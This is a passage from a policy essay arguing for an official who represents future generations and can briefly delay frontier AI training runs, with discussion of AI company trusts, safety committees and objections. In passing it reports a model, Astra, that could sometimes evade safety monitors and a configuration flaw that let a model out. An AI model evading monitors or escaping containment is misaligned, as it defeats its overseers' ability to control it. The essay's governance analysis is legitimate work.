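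If a proxy could see the safety case before a restart, she could ask questions and require written answers. On 27 August she might have asked what OpenAI had learned since 18 August, how far it relied on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade, and how much safer the run would be after two more weeks of work. An inspector who cared only about people alive today would ask the first two questions too. The third matters more to the proxy, because a small reduction in risk can justify a short delay for the sake of future generations even when the benefit to people alive today would not.

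The public would need to see a company's written reasons. The Welsh Government marked a recommendation from its Future Generations Commissioner as "adopted" because it already had a checklist, and a company could give a proxy an equally easy answer. The proxy should be able to publish the exchange, leaving out details that would help hackers or rivals, and to say when a company had refused to answer.

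She would also need some power to delay a run, because a company could otherwise restart it before answering her questions. A modest version would let her delay it for two weeks from the day she received the safety case. She could extend this once, by another two weeks, if the answers were inadequate, and after that only the government could stop the run. This is much less than a veto, but it would have been enough to matter in August, when OpenAI restarted its run ten days after telling the public about the hold. Asking a company to wait before starting is also easier than asking it to stop, because the company loses less work by waiting.

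If the wait in August had been two weeks longer, engineers might have found the configuration flaw that let a model out in September, or they might have spent the time on something else.

A proxy who used these powers would make enemies, so she would need a long fixed term, removal only for misconduct, and a budget that ministers could not cut without a vote in parliament. Hungary's parliament removed similar protections, so it would be better to put them in the constitution than in an ordinary law. She would also need stable contacts inside the companies. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assessed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said the research leaders for each risk now report to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). A law could require each company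 to name one senior person who must answer the proxy, however it arranged its teams.

### Trustees inside the companies

Some companies already have bodies that are supposed to act for humanity, and these are much closer to the companies' decisions than any public office is. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said the trustees would choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trust shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

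The phrase does not mention people who do not yet exist. "Long-term" suggests them, but a trustee could reasonably take it to mean the lasting interests of people alive today. It also doesn't specify whether humanity's survival matters apart from the benefit to anyone in particular.

The legal form of Anthropic's trust suits the problem of extinction fairly well. It is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, so the trustees would not have to show that people who may never be born have interests, but no guardian of the unborn could sue them for neglect either. By Anthropic's account, only the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust, and a big enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. If those terms still apply, the people who can weaken the trust include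 investors who would lose money from a delay.

The trustees can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but they cannot themselves order a training run to stop. The threat of removal may influence a chief executive over several years, but it would be of little use in a decision that takes ten days unless the trustees heard about the decision beforehand.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, "benefits all of humanity". The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and a committee of the foundation's board can review the company's safety decisions. When Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, she recorded that this committee could halt a model's release even if the model had passed the company's own risk tests. This formal power is stronger than any the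 Welsh, Hungarian or Israeli offices had. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its posts about the August hold, so it is hard to know whether the committee played any part.

Like "long-term benefit," "all of humanity" leaves unclear whether people not yet born count. A committee that took it to mean only people now alive could accept a much higher risk of extinction than one that included later generations, and both could honestly say they were following the mission. Either company could settle this by adding a sentence about humanity's survival and people not yet born. That would take little effort and no legislation, although the company could later remove the sentence.

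### Objections

The harm from any delay the proxy won would fall on people who are ill now. OpenAI's hold affected them less than it might seem, because work on the company's products and some other research continued (Fortune, 2026), and doctors could keep using existing models. But if a two-week wait delayed a cure by two weeks, people would die who would otherwise have lived. By the earlier arithmetic, the wait would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. The proxy should not weigh this tradeoff alone. Patients' groups could read the published reasons and argue against a delay, and the government would decide on anything longer than a few weeks. Two-week delays to six large runs a year would add up to twelve weeks, so the law should probably limit the annual total.

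Companies often object that stopping alone would help more reckless competitors. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, arguing that a pause by one developer while others went ahead "could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more cautious than the rival.

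The risk that a delay would let competitors overtake a company is a good argument against a power that covers only that company. It is a weaker argument against an American office, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all have to wait on the same terms. Chinese developers would not, but a two-week delay would rarely let them overtake a company that was several months ahead. The risk grows if the delays are long or the lead is short. The proxy would have to consider this, because future generations would gain nothing from a delay that put a more careless developer in front.

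AI companies have themselves asked for rules that bind their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a letter asking the American government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI has also said that it wants an international body able to slow development, according to The Decoder. These statements are easy to make, and the companies may disagree when someone proposes actual rules. But having made them, the companies would find it harder to call a two-week wait unthinkable. If an international body existed, a UN envoy could also, for example, ask it to take later generations into account when it sets its limits.

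Critics could also say that an unelected official should not overrule a government that voters chose. That is a good reason not to create a permanent veto. A temporary delay is more familiar. Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most laws for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them anyway. In August, a private company made the decision, so there was no elected decision to overrule. A delay would have given the government time to make one. If the president preferred speed, he could have lifted the delay the same day, and the proxy's only effect would have been to make him take responsibility for that choice.

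The most serious objection is that ordinary safety regulation, on behalf of people alive today, would do nearly as much as a proxy would. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue roughly this in their chapter on what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes. They suppose that the United States could cut the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for at most $400 billion. If such a catastrophe would kill every American, that saves about 340,000 American lives on average, at roughly $1.2 million each, far less than the $10 million or so that American agencies already accept spending to save a life. Nobody can check the 0.1-point estimate, but the programme would still be worth its cost if it cut the risk by only an eighth as much.

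Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one that demanded large sacrifices for future people. Voters would also accept the first policy, because they would be paying for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley allow for some spending beyond this, since many citizens would willingly pay a little for humanity's long-term survival, and governments could respect that wish as they do other things voters care about. For example, a government could build shelters in which a small group would survive a disaster and start again. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them, because they would save very few living people.

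The argument is persuasive about spending but less persuasive about when to launch, because a regulator who served only the living would stop waiting sooner than later generations would want. However, AI developers are not yet close to the point where the interests of the living and of later generations clearly diverge. In August, a good regulator for the living would have wanted the same documents, the same interviews and probably the same delay as a proxy for the unborn.

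It would therefore make sense to build the regulator first, with its specialists and legal powers, and then place a small office for future generations beside it. The proxy would see whatever the regulator saw and would need only a few experts of her own. But she could end up needing the regulator's approval to act, as Hungary's deputy for future generations needs the commissioner's agreement for the most important steps. She should be able to publish an objection and impose the two-week delay without the regulator's permission.
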